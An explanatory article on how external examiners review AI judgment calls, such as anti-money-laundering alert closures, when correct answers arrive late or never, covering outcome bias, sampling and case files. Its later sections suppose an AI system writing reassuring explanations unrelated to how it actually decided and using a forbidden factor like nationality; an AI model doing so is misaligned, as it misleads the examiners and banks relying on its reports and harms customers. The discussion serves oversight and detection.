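# External review of AI judgment calls when the right answer comes late or never

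## What is being reviewed, and why there may be no answer to check against

In an external review of AI judgment calls, people outside an organisation examine decisions that the organisation's AI system makes or shapes by weighing evidence. Typical decisions are whether a pattern of payments looks suspicious, whether an insurer should pay a claim and whether a bank should grant a loan. Checking an AI system usually means comparing its outputs with the right answers. For these decisions, the right answers often come years later or never, so reviewers have to use other evidence: case files, expert opinions, tests of the system, comparisons with similar systems and the few outcomes that become known.

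### Judgments, rules, calculations and forecasts

A judgment-based decision, sometimes called a qualitative decision, is made by weighing evidence under a standard such as "suspicious" or "reasonable", with no rule that fixes the answer. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a clerk can apply that rule by reading the amount or adding up a customer's deposits. But banks must also file a suspicious activity report, a confidential notice to the authorities, when a bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that transactions of $5,000 or more may involve money laundering or have no apparent lawful purpose. Arithmetic can't settle whether there is reason to suspect. A customer who deposits $9,500 in cash every Friday may be splitting deposits to stay under the reporting limit, or may run a busy café. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part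 of the manual that US bank examiners follow, calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment".

Forecasts also go beyond the facts at hand, but some can be checked quickly. If a system predicts how much cash a bank's machines will pay out tomorrow, the bank knows by tomorrow night how wrong the prediction was. After a few months, the bank can judge the system by its track record and doesn't need to ask an expert whether the predictions were sensible. A loan decision also rests on a forecast that the applicant will repay, but it takes years to find out whether that forecast was right.

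Character Lab's *Judgment Endnotes*, which draw on the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, define a judgment as a question whose correct answer nobody knows, but where people can reasonably expect that a correct answer exists and that qualified people will disagree only within limits. These expectations separate judgment from taste, and external review depends on them. If any verdict on the Friday deposits were as good as any other, an examiner would have nothing to examine. In some fields disagreement does not stay within limits, so this has to be checked field by field.

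### Ground truth

Ground truth is the correct answer someone could score a decision against if they knew it. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly, as verifiable measurements about the real world. AI developers often use the term more loosely, for the labels in the data they train and test a system on.

The labels an AI tool learns from can be wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring tool that learns from past candidates, each labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". Somebody chose those labels, so a tool that reproduces them perfectly is only as good as that person's opinion. The article is based on an 11-month study of managers at a health care organisation who were trying out five AI tools. Vendors had promised impressive results for all five,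 but several did extremely poorly. The article concludes that examining a tool's ground truth, the labels treated as correct, is an effective way to judge its quality. Five tools at one organisation cannot show how common the problem is, but they are enough to make an accuracy figure on its own look like weak evidence.

### Five ways for the answer to be missing

The reason ground truth is missing determines what an examiner can do about it. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace, distinguishes ground truth that is delayed, unknowable, expensive or withheld. People may also disagree about what the correct answer would be.

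The simplest case is an answer that comes late. A company approves a vendor, and evidence of fraud or compliance violations emerges years later. The time between a decision and its outcome is the blind period. An examiner can in principle wait for the outcome, but by then the AI system may have made many thousands more decisions, and its developers may well have replaced it.

Waiting does not help when the answer is unknowable. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Chen and colleagues cite the example of bail, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The observed outcomes are selective because they cover only the people whom the bank accepted or the court released.

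Sometimes experts could produce a good answer, but doing so for every case would take too much of their time. Chen and colleagues suggest that three specialists who each spent five hours on a research paper would reach a highly reliable verdict, but a conference with 1,000 submissions would need 15,000 hours of such review. An examiner can still use this method on a sample. The result is a reference judgment, meaning the verdict of a reviewer or panel that stands in for ground truth and may itself be wrong.

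Ground truth is withheld when somebody could obtain it fairly easily but does not collect or share it. Organisations may, for instance, resist tracking how accurate their own human reviewers are. Ground truth can also be withheld without any wish to hide it. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that US law enforcement agencies use banks' suspicious activity reports in their investigations but mostly do not record what the reports contributed. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, therefore cannot give banks comprehensive feedback. In 2021, Congress ordered the Justice Department to supply yearly statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted provided these statistics, although its second annual report contained more figures than its first.

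GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive government-wide data on how illicit-finance investigations end, and recommended that the Justice Department develop a way to produce the data. The department was building on the information system of its organised-crime task forces, but it shut down the task force programme in 2025. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

Records of the decisions can be missing too. In October 2025 US regulators told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (summarised in *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*, 2025). The examiners' manual still contains older advice to write down the reasons, but FFIEC now refers examiners to the newer guidance. If a bank doesn't document such a decision, an examiner may lack the reasons for it as well as its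 outcome.

In contested cases, competent people disagree about what would count as correct, so more facts would not settle the matter. Harvey and colleagues give the example of creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly and which people may define differently. Even physical measurements can be defined in more than one way. The length of a forearm could be the length of either of two bones inside it or the distance between two points on the skin.

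Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented user messages on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters' scores match and close to 0 when the scores have almost nothing in common. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about the responses on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the researchers traced the differences to coherent clinical outlooks that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural background. Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general disagree, and these three judged isolated texts without a patient's history. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof, which seems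 a suitably limited claim. Still, an examiner who averaged the three scores would get a number that might represent nobody's view of good care.

### Who the examiners are and what they do

An external examiner is a reviewer outside the organisation that runs the AI system, usually a supervisor or someone acting for one. A supervisor is a public authority that oversees an institution continuously and can demand access and changes. Bank supervisors examine lending and controls against crime, and insurance supervisors look at how insurers handle claims. Health and benefits reviewers re-examine decisions on treatment or public support. Regulators and courts also appoint outside experts when they lack staff or specialist knowledge.

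The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) provides an example of how such powers are used. In 2021 it reviewed financial-crime controls at challenger banks (young competitors of the established high-street banks) and found serious concerns at one of them, Starling. The bank agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers until its controls improved. It repeatedly broke that requirement, and the FCA later fined it £28,959,426 for this and for failings in its sanctions screening.

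Much of an examiner's work on judgment-based decisions is case review, in which experts use the case files to re-examine a sample of decisions. Peer benchmarking compares one institution's or system's decisions with those of others on the same or similar cases. A financial audit, by contrast, produces an independent opinion on whether financial statements are free of material misstatement under an accounting framework.

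### An example: 10,000 alerts a month

In an invented example, a bank's monitoring software raises an alert whenever a customer's payments look unusual. An AI system handles the 10,000 alerts raised each month. It closes 9,000 and escalates 1,000 to the bank's staff for a possible report to the authorities. The bank rarely learns whether any of these customers was laundering money.

Real banks have begun to work in roughly this way. Starling now runs an AI agent that investigates an anti-money-laundering (AML) alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts*. The bank has not published its alert volumes or how much humans review the agent's work. The US software supplier FIS has a more cautious design. Its agent only makes recommendations, and an analyst must confirm each case before it closes,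 according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). The invented bank's system, by contrast, closes alerts on its own.

*AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a project of researchers at AI Sweden and two Swedish banks, points out that a report to the authorities does not confirm laundering. Staff who face a stream of false alarms may report a customer out of caution. A conviction would confirm it, but courts are slow and agencies do not pass results back, so the bank rarely hears of one promptly, if at all, and by then launderers may have changed their methods. An investigator may also wrongly close a case, and usually nothing later exposes the mistake. A full investigation of 9,000 closed alerts would cost too much, and careful investigators can differ over what is suspicious.

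### Accurate against what?

Suppose the system's vendor says that it is 95% accurate, which most naturally means that 95% of its decisions match the facts about who was laundering money. Nobody at the bank has those facts, but the claim is questionable even without them. Say that 100 of the 10,000 alerts involve real laundering. If the system escalates all 100 and 900 others, those 900 count as errors, and its accuracy is 91%. A system that closed every alert would be 99% accurate but catch no laundering. To be 95% accurate while escalating 1,000 alerts, the system would need at least 500 of those escalations to involve real laundering.

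Perhaps the vendor means agreement with human analysts who looked at the same alerts. Analysts can be wrong, but at least their verdicts exist. Agreement of 95% leaves 500 disagreements a month, and those can fall in very different places:

| Alerts the analysts would escalate | System escalates, analysts would close | System closes, analysts would escalate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 95% |
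| 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,500 | 0 | 500 | 95% |

The system in the top row wastes some staff time, while the one in the bottom row closes a third of the alerts that the analysts would have escalated. Both have the same headline figure, but an examiner who cares about missed laundering would treat them as quite different systems.

The figure could also mean that staff went on to report 950 of the 1,000 escalated customers. It would then measure how often the bank's staff agreed with the system's escalations, and would not cover the 9,000 closed alerts.

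It could also come from a test on research data. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model must dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert. Public data sets mostly label activity only as suspicious or not, so the study converts those labels into the three actions. "Escalate" is correct for alerts labeled suspicious, "dismiss" is correct for clearly normal ones, and borderline cases can be assigned to "monitor" by a score band or a preset threshold. The study states this conversion openly, which makes comparisons between models fair, but accuracy still means agreement with the conversion. Simulated data have no unknown launderers, because the researchers plant the laundering themselves. In one data set that Östman and colleagues generated, 1,850 of 100,000 accounts launder money, so a detector that flagged no accounts would be 98.15% accurate.

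The same question applies to familiar industry statistics. The Paypers cites a 2023 estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives. An alert usually counts as a false positive because an investigator dismissed it, and seldom because anyone established that the customer was honest.

Actual laundering may not be the right thing to measure against. The FFIEC notes that US banks have no duty to investigate or confirm the underlying crime; they must report what they have reason to suspect. A bank can therefore be right to report a customer who turns out to be honest, or not to report a skilled launderer who gave no grounds for suspicion. Under that standard, "95% accurate" would mean that 95% of the system's decisions were right on the evidence available when it made them, and the only way to check is to have someone else judge the same evidence.

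## Judging a decision apart from its result

Anyone who later reviews the same evidence may know how the case turned out, which was not known when the system made its decision. People find this knowledge hard to set aside, and it can make a careful decision look negligent or a careless one look fine.

### Two identical closures

Suppose the invented bank's system handles alerts on two café owners who each deposit about $9,500 in cash every Friday. Both have banked there for six years and told the bank to expect takings of this size, and their card sales and supplier payments fit a busy café. The system checks the same records for both and closes both alerts. Three years later, a court convicts one owner of laundering drug money through the café, while nobody ever accuses the other.

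The two files looked the same when the system closed the alerts, so if one closure was sound, the other was too. The same reasoning applies if the system closed both alerts without opening the account records:

| | Owner later convicted | Owner never accused |
|---|---|---|
| System checked the records and found a good explanation | Sound decision, bad result | Sound decision, good result |
| System closed the alert without checking | Unsound decision, bad result | Unsound decision, good result |

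A reviewer who judges by results would count the left column as errors and the right column as successes. That is unfair to the system in the top left cell, but the bottom right cell should worry a supervisor more. Courts convict few bank customers, so most careless closures fall in the bottom right cell, and a reviewer who starts from bad results never finds them.

Sound decisions also lead to bad results some of the time. Suppose one in 200 customers with files like these is laundering money. A system that closes 1,000 such alerts will miss about five launderers, however carefully it works. It could catch them by escalating all 1,000 alerts, but about 995 of the investigations would be pointless. A reviewer can ask whether catching the five would justify the extra investigations without knowing who the five are.

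Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, makes the same point about insurance. A claim that looks routine may become expensive for reasons no reasonable procedure could have anticipated, and a mishandled claim may settle cheaply. He also warns against testing AI systems on historical cases labeled by their results. If every claim that stayed cheap counts as correctly handled, the system's score reflects luck as well as quality.

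### The argument, premise by premise

The case for setting the result aside has four premises:

1. A review of a decision assesses how well the decider chose, given the options and what was at stake.
2. A decider can respond only to information that it had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort, when it chose.
3. The result was not part of that information.
4. Two decisions are equally good if they rest on the same information and reasoning and involve the same options and stakes.

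The two careful café closures are therefore equally good, and the conviction alone is no reason to rate one lower. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, remark that an outcome by itself could make a decision better only if the decider were clairvoyant.

In practice, most disputes are about what information the decider could have obtained. If a public court record showed that the convicted owner had an earlier fraud conviction, and the system never searched such records, the closure may have been poor, but if so, it was poor whether or not he was laundering money this time. Baron and Hershey note that complaints about missing information are equally true after good and bad outcomes, although people notice them more after a bad one. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the same criticism would have seemed fair if the customer had been honest.

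People may reasonably reject the first premise for some purposes. For example, a court deciding what a bank owes a victim has to consider the harm. Baron and Hershey accept that it often makes sense to punish worse consequences more severely, partly because it is hard to find out what somebody knew. Their argument is about the quality of the decision, and a supervisor may have other questions to answer.

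They also accept two indirect uses of results. A result can be evidence of what the decider knew, so a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision if reviewers have nothing else to go on. When similar decisions recur, results can also correct beliefs about the odds, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps show how many are red. Neither use helps a reviewer who has the complete file on one decision and already knows the odds.

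### What people do when they know the result

People who rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly show outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. To separate the two, Baron and Hershey told participants the odds.

In their first experiment, 20 students read 15 descriptions of medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides that a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of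 a case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller.

The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included. A later experiment with 40 people therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel and a rating scale from 30 to −30. A man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

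Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large gap of 1.10 standard deviations. Most participants believed that outcomes should count, so by their own standards they made no mistake. Ratings from the 44 who thought outcomes should not count still differed by 0.64 standard deviations, although a group that small gives only a rough estimate.

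Professional reviewers show the bias too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists whether the care was appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case, according to Cooper's conference report, *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

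When the researchers changed the injury described in a file from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed it from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The effect appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient in the study came to some harm, so the results don't show how the same reviewers would have rated care that ended well. But the reviewers did much the same job as an external examiner, because they applied their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice to somebody else's file.

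*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 supervising doctors graded trainees in six invented cases. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version and turns out to have a clot in the other, but the trainee's mistake is the same. Across the six cases, supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The pass mark was 6, so the average grade was a pass when the outcome was good and a fail when it was bad.

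About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's process and hardly any mentioned the outcome, so a reader would have had little chance of spotting the bias from them. Writing the comments did not help the supervisors either, as their scores stayed much the same when they graded the trainees again.

Expertise seems to help somewhat. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) asked 212 people to judge three hospital incidents, varying whether the patient came to little harm, suffered severe harm or died. After a death, participants held staff modestly more responsible (3.25 against 2.99 on a five-point scale) and chose punitive recommendations more often. The outcome did not affect how avoidable they thought the incidents were. The 41 experts in patient safety showed the same tendencies to a lesser extent.

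Replacing the human reviewer with a language model would not obviously solve the problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a known bias of AI judges called *fallacy oversight*, in which a judge may overlook errors in the reasoning and attend only to whether the final answer is correct. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines models that write themselves lessons after a task. In 256 simulated settings, a previous run had used either the more or the less reliable of two tools, and the researchers then assigned success or failure. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the instructions for writing lessons made models less likely to pick the worse tool later, after an unlucky failure; they then did so 7.5% of the time. So instructions can reduce the effect of luck on models' later choices, at least in a setting this simple.

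Human reviewers should not see the outcome until they have recorded their verdict. Telling them to ignore it is a weak substitute, because even people who agree that it is irrelevant respond to it. None of the experiments on people described here included a group that wasn't told the outcome, so they don't show whether knowing of a success raises ratings of a decision more than knowing of a failure lowers them. Withholding the outcome prevents both effects, whichever is larger. Keeping it out of the file takes some preparation, which is part of conducting a case review.

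### The US standard for suspicious activity reports

US bank examiners already work under a standard that puts process before results. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of their manual, accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. It treats the decision to file a report as subjective, so it directs examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective process for making these decisions rather than on individual decisions.

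FFIEC describes a process with five parts: spotting unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to file, filing the report and following up if the activity continues. It expects a bank to have enough experienced staff and a clear route from the first alert to somebody with authority to decide. If a committee decides, the bank should have a defined way to resolve disagreements. The invented bank's AI system works in the second part. When it closes an alert, nobody considers whether to file, so closing the alert has the same effect as deciding not to file.

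Examiners may review individual decisions to test the process. But if the bank has an established process, followed its own policies and decided not to file a report, examiners should not criticise it for not filing unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. The chapter defines neither term and refers examiners to the agencies' joint statement on enforcement.

Under this standard, the conviction of one café owner would not on its own count against the bank. However, if the owner had laundered $40 million, an examiner might call the bank's failure "significant" because of the sum, even if the file contained no sign of laundering. The rest of the standard better fits a reading in which a failure is significant if the bank overlooked strong evidence or a large part of its business.

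Examiners focus on the bank's process, but they also test it against actual accounts. Under FFIEC procedures, they choose customer accounts, obtain the account-opening papers and two to three months of statements, and look for unusual activity themselves. Then they check whether the bank's monitoring caught what they found. They ask managers whether the activity has a reasonable explanation, decide whether the bank missed anything it should have reported, and trace the cause of any weakness, such as a badly chosen filter.

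Examiners also sample the bank's decisions to file or not to file, and check whether they are "supported and reasonable" and adequately documented. To do this, they have to judge the substance of a case. An examiner should not object to a decision just because they would have decided differently, but a decision that no sensible investigator could defend is evidence that the process isn't working.

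### What the October 2025 answers changed

In October 2025, FinCEN and four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions advised, in answers to frequently asked questions, that banks need not document decisions not to file (FinCEN, 2025). If a bank still chooses to document such a decision, a short statement will usually be enough, although complex cases may merit more.

The agencies presented this as a clarification that did not change the legal requirements. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* calls it a reversal of longstanding guidance. Both descriptions are fair. FinCEN had never required banks to record such decisions, but it had encouraged them to do so since 2006. The examiners' manual gives the same advice, so banks had good reason to treat it as an expectation. Banks had complained that the paperwork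 was "increasingly onerous", and a Treasury under secretary acknowledged the complaint shortly before the FAQs came out, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

The examiners' instructions do not yet fully reflect the FAQs and still have examiners check whether a bank's policies cover documenting decisions not to file. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), a specialist at one of the agencies said they were assessing their procedures in light of the FAQs. The only later revision to the chapter listed in FFIEC's *Change History Log* (2026) removed references to reputation risk.

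Reduced documentation most weakens later review of decisions not to file a report, where review matters most. Banks must keep the reports they file, with supporting documents, for five years, but a decision not to file may now leave no explanation. Those decisions include any case in which a bank considered laundering and wrongly dismissed it.

An examiner can still rebuild much of the evidence from account records and ask whether it justified the decision. But she may be unable to tell whether anybody looked at that evidence at the time, in which case she can't tell the careful closures in the table above from the careless ones. A thin file also leaves her little to go on except the result, so she is more likely to fall back on judging by it, and Baron and Hershey think results are fair evidence in that situation.

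Banks have their own reason to keep records, because their protection from criticism depends on having followed their process. Forvis Mazars' *FinCEN Provides Relief on Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2025) advises them to continue documenting investigations, because records of decisions not to file can show what kinds of activity a bank reviewed and how thoroughly.

The complaint that documenting decisions is a burden also applies less to AI systems than to staff, because software can automatically log which records it opened, which version of the system ran and what it decided. An examiner would learn more from such a log than from a paragraph of reasons, because a language model can write reasons for any decision, including one it reached on other grounds.

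### Hard cases for a process standard

A monitoring system can miss a whole class of crime even if every alert it raises has a flawless file. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter for structuring (splitting cash deposits to avoid the reporting limit) flags only daily cash above $10,000. People who structure deposits often stay just below that amount, so the filter misses them. Sampling closed alerts would not reveal the problem, because the missed deposits never raised an alert. The examiner has to start from customer accounts, as the procedures direct.

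Proposed changes to US rules would make this kind of failure easier to name. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed distinguishing flaws in the design of a bank's programme from failures in running it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. If a bank faithfully applied a useless filter, the flaw would be in the programme's design. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed focusing supervision on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

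If a tired analyst misjudges a café owner, the mistake may end there, but an AI system that makes the same mistake may well repeat it for every café owner with a similar file. A reviewer who finds one bad closure should therefore look for others like it before calling it isolated.

A system can also reach a sound decision in a way it isn't permitted to. Suppose it escalates a customer whose payments are suspicious, but the deciding factor was his nationality, which the bank's policy forbids it to consider. The decision passes if a reviewer checks only the result or whether the file supports the escalation. But the system used a forbidden factor, and doing so will harm other customers whose payments are innocent. A reviewer should therefore record separately whether the evidence supports the decision and whether the system reached it in a permitted way. The file alone may not show how the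 system reached its decision, so the reviewer may have to run the case again with a different nationality and see whether the decision changes.

It is difficult to say that a model acted in bad faith, because the term normally implies dishonesty or an improper motive, and it is unclear whether a model has motives in the relevant sense. An examiner can often avoid the question by looking at the conduct of the people responsible for the model. FFIEC's procedures warn that a bank should not set the volume of alerts and investigations solely to suit its existing staff. If managers told the supplier to make the system close more alerts because investigators were overloaded, and ignored a test showing that it then missed obvious cases, their messages and the record of changes would be evidence of bad faith.

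A system might learn in training to write reassuring explanations that have little to do with its decisions, without anyone at the bank wanting or knowing it. False explanations from a human investigator would suggest bad faith. With a model, an examiner has a stronger case under the exception for significant failures, which does not depend on motive. False explanations throughout the files would surely qualify, since they make the bank's own checks unreliable.

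### Does process review reward paperwork?

Critics of process review can argue that it rewards banks for tidy files whether or not they catch criminals. A bank that knows examiners will read its explanations has a reason to spend money on them. Language models make this worse because they can fill every file with fluent, relevant prose at almost no cost, so a well-written file no longer shows that anybody took care. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* similarly says that the 2026 reforms should lead to better reports and help investigators disrupt crime, not just reduce technical deficiencies.

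The objection is valid for reviews that examine only the case file. A process is worth following only if it tends to produce good decisions, and examiners cannot establish that from the file alone. They therefore need checks that a bank cannot pass by writing better explanations. They need to re-decide a sample of cases from the underlying records before reading the system's explanation, and to look for suspicious activity in accounts the system never flagged.

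Late outcomes provide another check, provided that reviewers apply them to groups of decisions. In the café example, an estimated one in 200 of the customers was laundering money, so soundly closing 1,000 alerts would let through about five launderers. If courts eventually convicted 40 of those customers, reviewers would be wrong to mark the 40 closures as careless, because each may have been reasonable on the evidence available. But the estimate would be badly wrong, and once the bank knew that, it could no longer defend closing the next such alert on the same evidence.

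## How a case review is carried out

To have closed alerts judged again, an examiner has to choose which alerts to include, reconstruct the information the system had about each one, and find reviewers who can judge them without knowing how they ended. A mistake in the early steps can spoil the result even if the reviewers are good. For example, if the bank picks the alerts, the results reflect its selection rather than the quality of the system's decisions.

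*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that followed most of these steps at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The study tested AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible mistake looks. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. The clinicians still made every decision, so the study measured the tool's effect on their decisions. An examiner could review a system that decides alone in much the same way.

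### Defining the population

The population is the full set of decisions the review's conclusion will cover. For the invented bank, it might be the 9,000 alerts the system closed in March. A finding about those closures does not apply to the 1,000 escalated alerts or to customers whose payments never raised an alert.

The examiner also has to settle what counts as one decision. If a café owner set off six alerts in March, a sample of alerts is six times as likely to include him as a customer who set off one. Sampling alerts works for estimating how many closures were wrong, but it would distort an estimate of how many customers the bank misjudged.

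The list of decisions should come from the system's logs, and the examiner should check that it is complete. If the software raised 10,000 alerts but the bank can show only 9,800 closures and escalations, the examiner should look for the missing 200, which may be alerts that the system failed to process. If the supplier replaced the model on 15 March, that month's decisions came from two different systems, and a single error rate for March would not accurately describe either one.

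Exclusions can greatly shrink a population. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the study period. Korom and colleagues excluded several kinds of visits, including telemedicine and dental visits, as well as patients who had not agreed to the use of their data, which left 40,745 visits. These exclusions are sensible, but the results do not directly cover the excluded visits, which were more than half of the total.

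Some insurance audits deliberately draw on a broad population of cases. CAR, which takes on motor insurance risks from insurers in Massachusetts, audits how those insurers handle claims. Under CAR's *Commercial Claims Performance Standards* (2026), the audits cover both the policies an insurer passed on to CAR and those it wrote voluntarily. An insurer may take less care over claims that somebody else will pay for, and an auditor needs to see both kinds of policy to detect this.

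### How many files are enough

The examiner should draw the files at random from the complete list. Suppose she reviews 60 of the month's 9,000 closures and finds no serious errors. If a share *p* of all closures contained a serious error, the chance of drawing 60 files without one would be (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is no higher than about 4.9%, but that rate would still mean about 440 closures with serious errors that month.

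The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean files. With 300 clean files, it falls to about 1%, or 90 closures. One serious error among 60 files would raise it to about 7.7%, or 690 closures.

Small samples also miss real problems. If 1% of closures contained a serious error, a random sample of 60 would include none of those closures 55% of the time. A bank could then truthfully report that an outside expert had found nothing wrong, though another expert might find an error by drawing different files.

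The size of the population hardly affects the limit unless the sample includes a large share of it. Sixty clean files give nearly the same limit whether the bank closed 9,000 alerts or 900,000. Rules that set the sample at a fixed percentage of cases can therefore mislead. In a Utah pilot where an AI system prescribes acne creams, a physician will eventually check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In a month with 200 prescriptions, 10% is 20 files, and even if all 20 are clean, the error rate could be as high as around 13%. At the invented bank, 10% would be 900 files, and if all were clean, the limit would be about 0.3%.

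Reviewers also need larger samples when errors are common. NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, explains in a draft chapter on sampling for its examiners' handbook that estimates are least certain when half the files contain an error. Reviewers who expect an error rate of 1% and find 20% will need more files than planned to measure it with the same precision.

Some supervisors set a tolerance in advance, which is the highest error rate they will accept in a sample. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the sample is 100 files. A bank with four errors passes, although its true error rate could be as high as about 9%. Another bank whose true rate is 4% would fail about one time in five by chance. A supervisor that wants to be confident the true rate is below 5% should apply the tolerance to the upper limit of the plausible true rate, which would allow only one error in 100 files.

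### Sampling the risky cases more heavily

A simple random sample of 200 closures would contain about 11 of the 500 that involve high-risk customers, too few to learn much about them. The examiner can instead divide the closures into groups, called strata, and draw separately from each. Suppose she takes 100 files from each of two groups:

| Group | Closures | Files reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in group |
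|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers | 500 | 100 | 12 | 60 |
| All other customers | 8,500 | 100 | 2 | 170 |
| Total | 9,000 | 200 | 14 | 230 |

Fourteen errors in 200 files is a rate of 7%, but half of the files came from a group that makes up less than 6% of the closures. If she weights each group by its size, she gets 230 errors in 9,000 closures, or about 2.6%. A bank that reported 7% would be overstating its problem. Pooling the files could also make a bank look better than it is, if it reviewed mostly easy cases.

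The weighted figure is still rough. Two errors in 100 files are compatible with anything from about 20 to 600 errors among the 8,500 ordinary closures, so most of the uncertainty comes from the group that looked safer. If the examiner cared only about the overall rate, she would have done better to draw about 24 of her 200 files from the high-risk group and the rest from the ordinary closures. But she may have good reason to review more high-risk files, because the 12% error rate in that group matters in itself and 24 files would have measured it poorly.

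She should also be careful about who defines "high-risk". If the strata come from the AI system's own risk scores, a customer whose risk the system badly underestimates is grouped with the ordinary closures, which are sampled least. Country, type of business and amount of cash are cruder measures, but they don't depend on the system under review.

### What goes into the file

The file should contain the inputs as the system received them, the model version, its instructions, its output and any changes a person made afterwards. Banks correct and update their records, so today's customer profile may include facts that were missing when the system ran. A reviewer using that profile could blame the system for not using information it never received.

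Penda assembled files of this kind in 2024, when its quality team audited an earlier version of AI Consult. For each of 100 randomly selected cases, the team read the clinician's notes from before the AI's advice, the advice itself and the notes from afterwards. This let the team distinguish bad advice from good advice that the clinician had ignored, and it found many cases of good advice being ignored. The team rated the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and excluded one case because the notes had too little detail. Korom and colleagues report that none of the advice was unsafe, but with only 99 rated cases, the true rate of harmful advice could still be about 3%.

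That audit doesn't apply to the tool in the 2025 study, which Penda had redesigned to run automatically throughout the visit. Penda also adjusted how readily the tool raised red alerts, mostly by rewriting its instructions and the examples in them, so the same model could behave quite differently from one week to the next. An examiner who knows only which model the bank uses therefore can't be sure that two files came from the same system.

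The reviewer also needs to know what the system could have looked up but did not. In the café example, a public court record might have changed the decision. This material belongs in a separate part of the file, because failing to look something up and misreading information the system already had require different remedies.

Even a carefully assembled written record can't tell reviewers everything that happened. The Penda physicians judged notes without seeing the patients. If a note doesn't mention allergies, the clinician may not have asked about them, or may have asked and not recorded the answer. AI Consult prompts clinicians about gaps in their notes as well as about their decisions, so some of the improvement in the ratings may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. This explanation is most plausible for history-taking, which improved the most.

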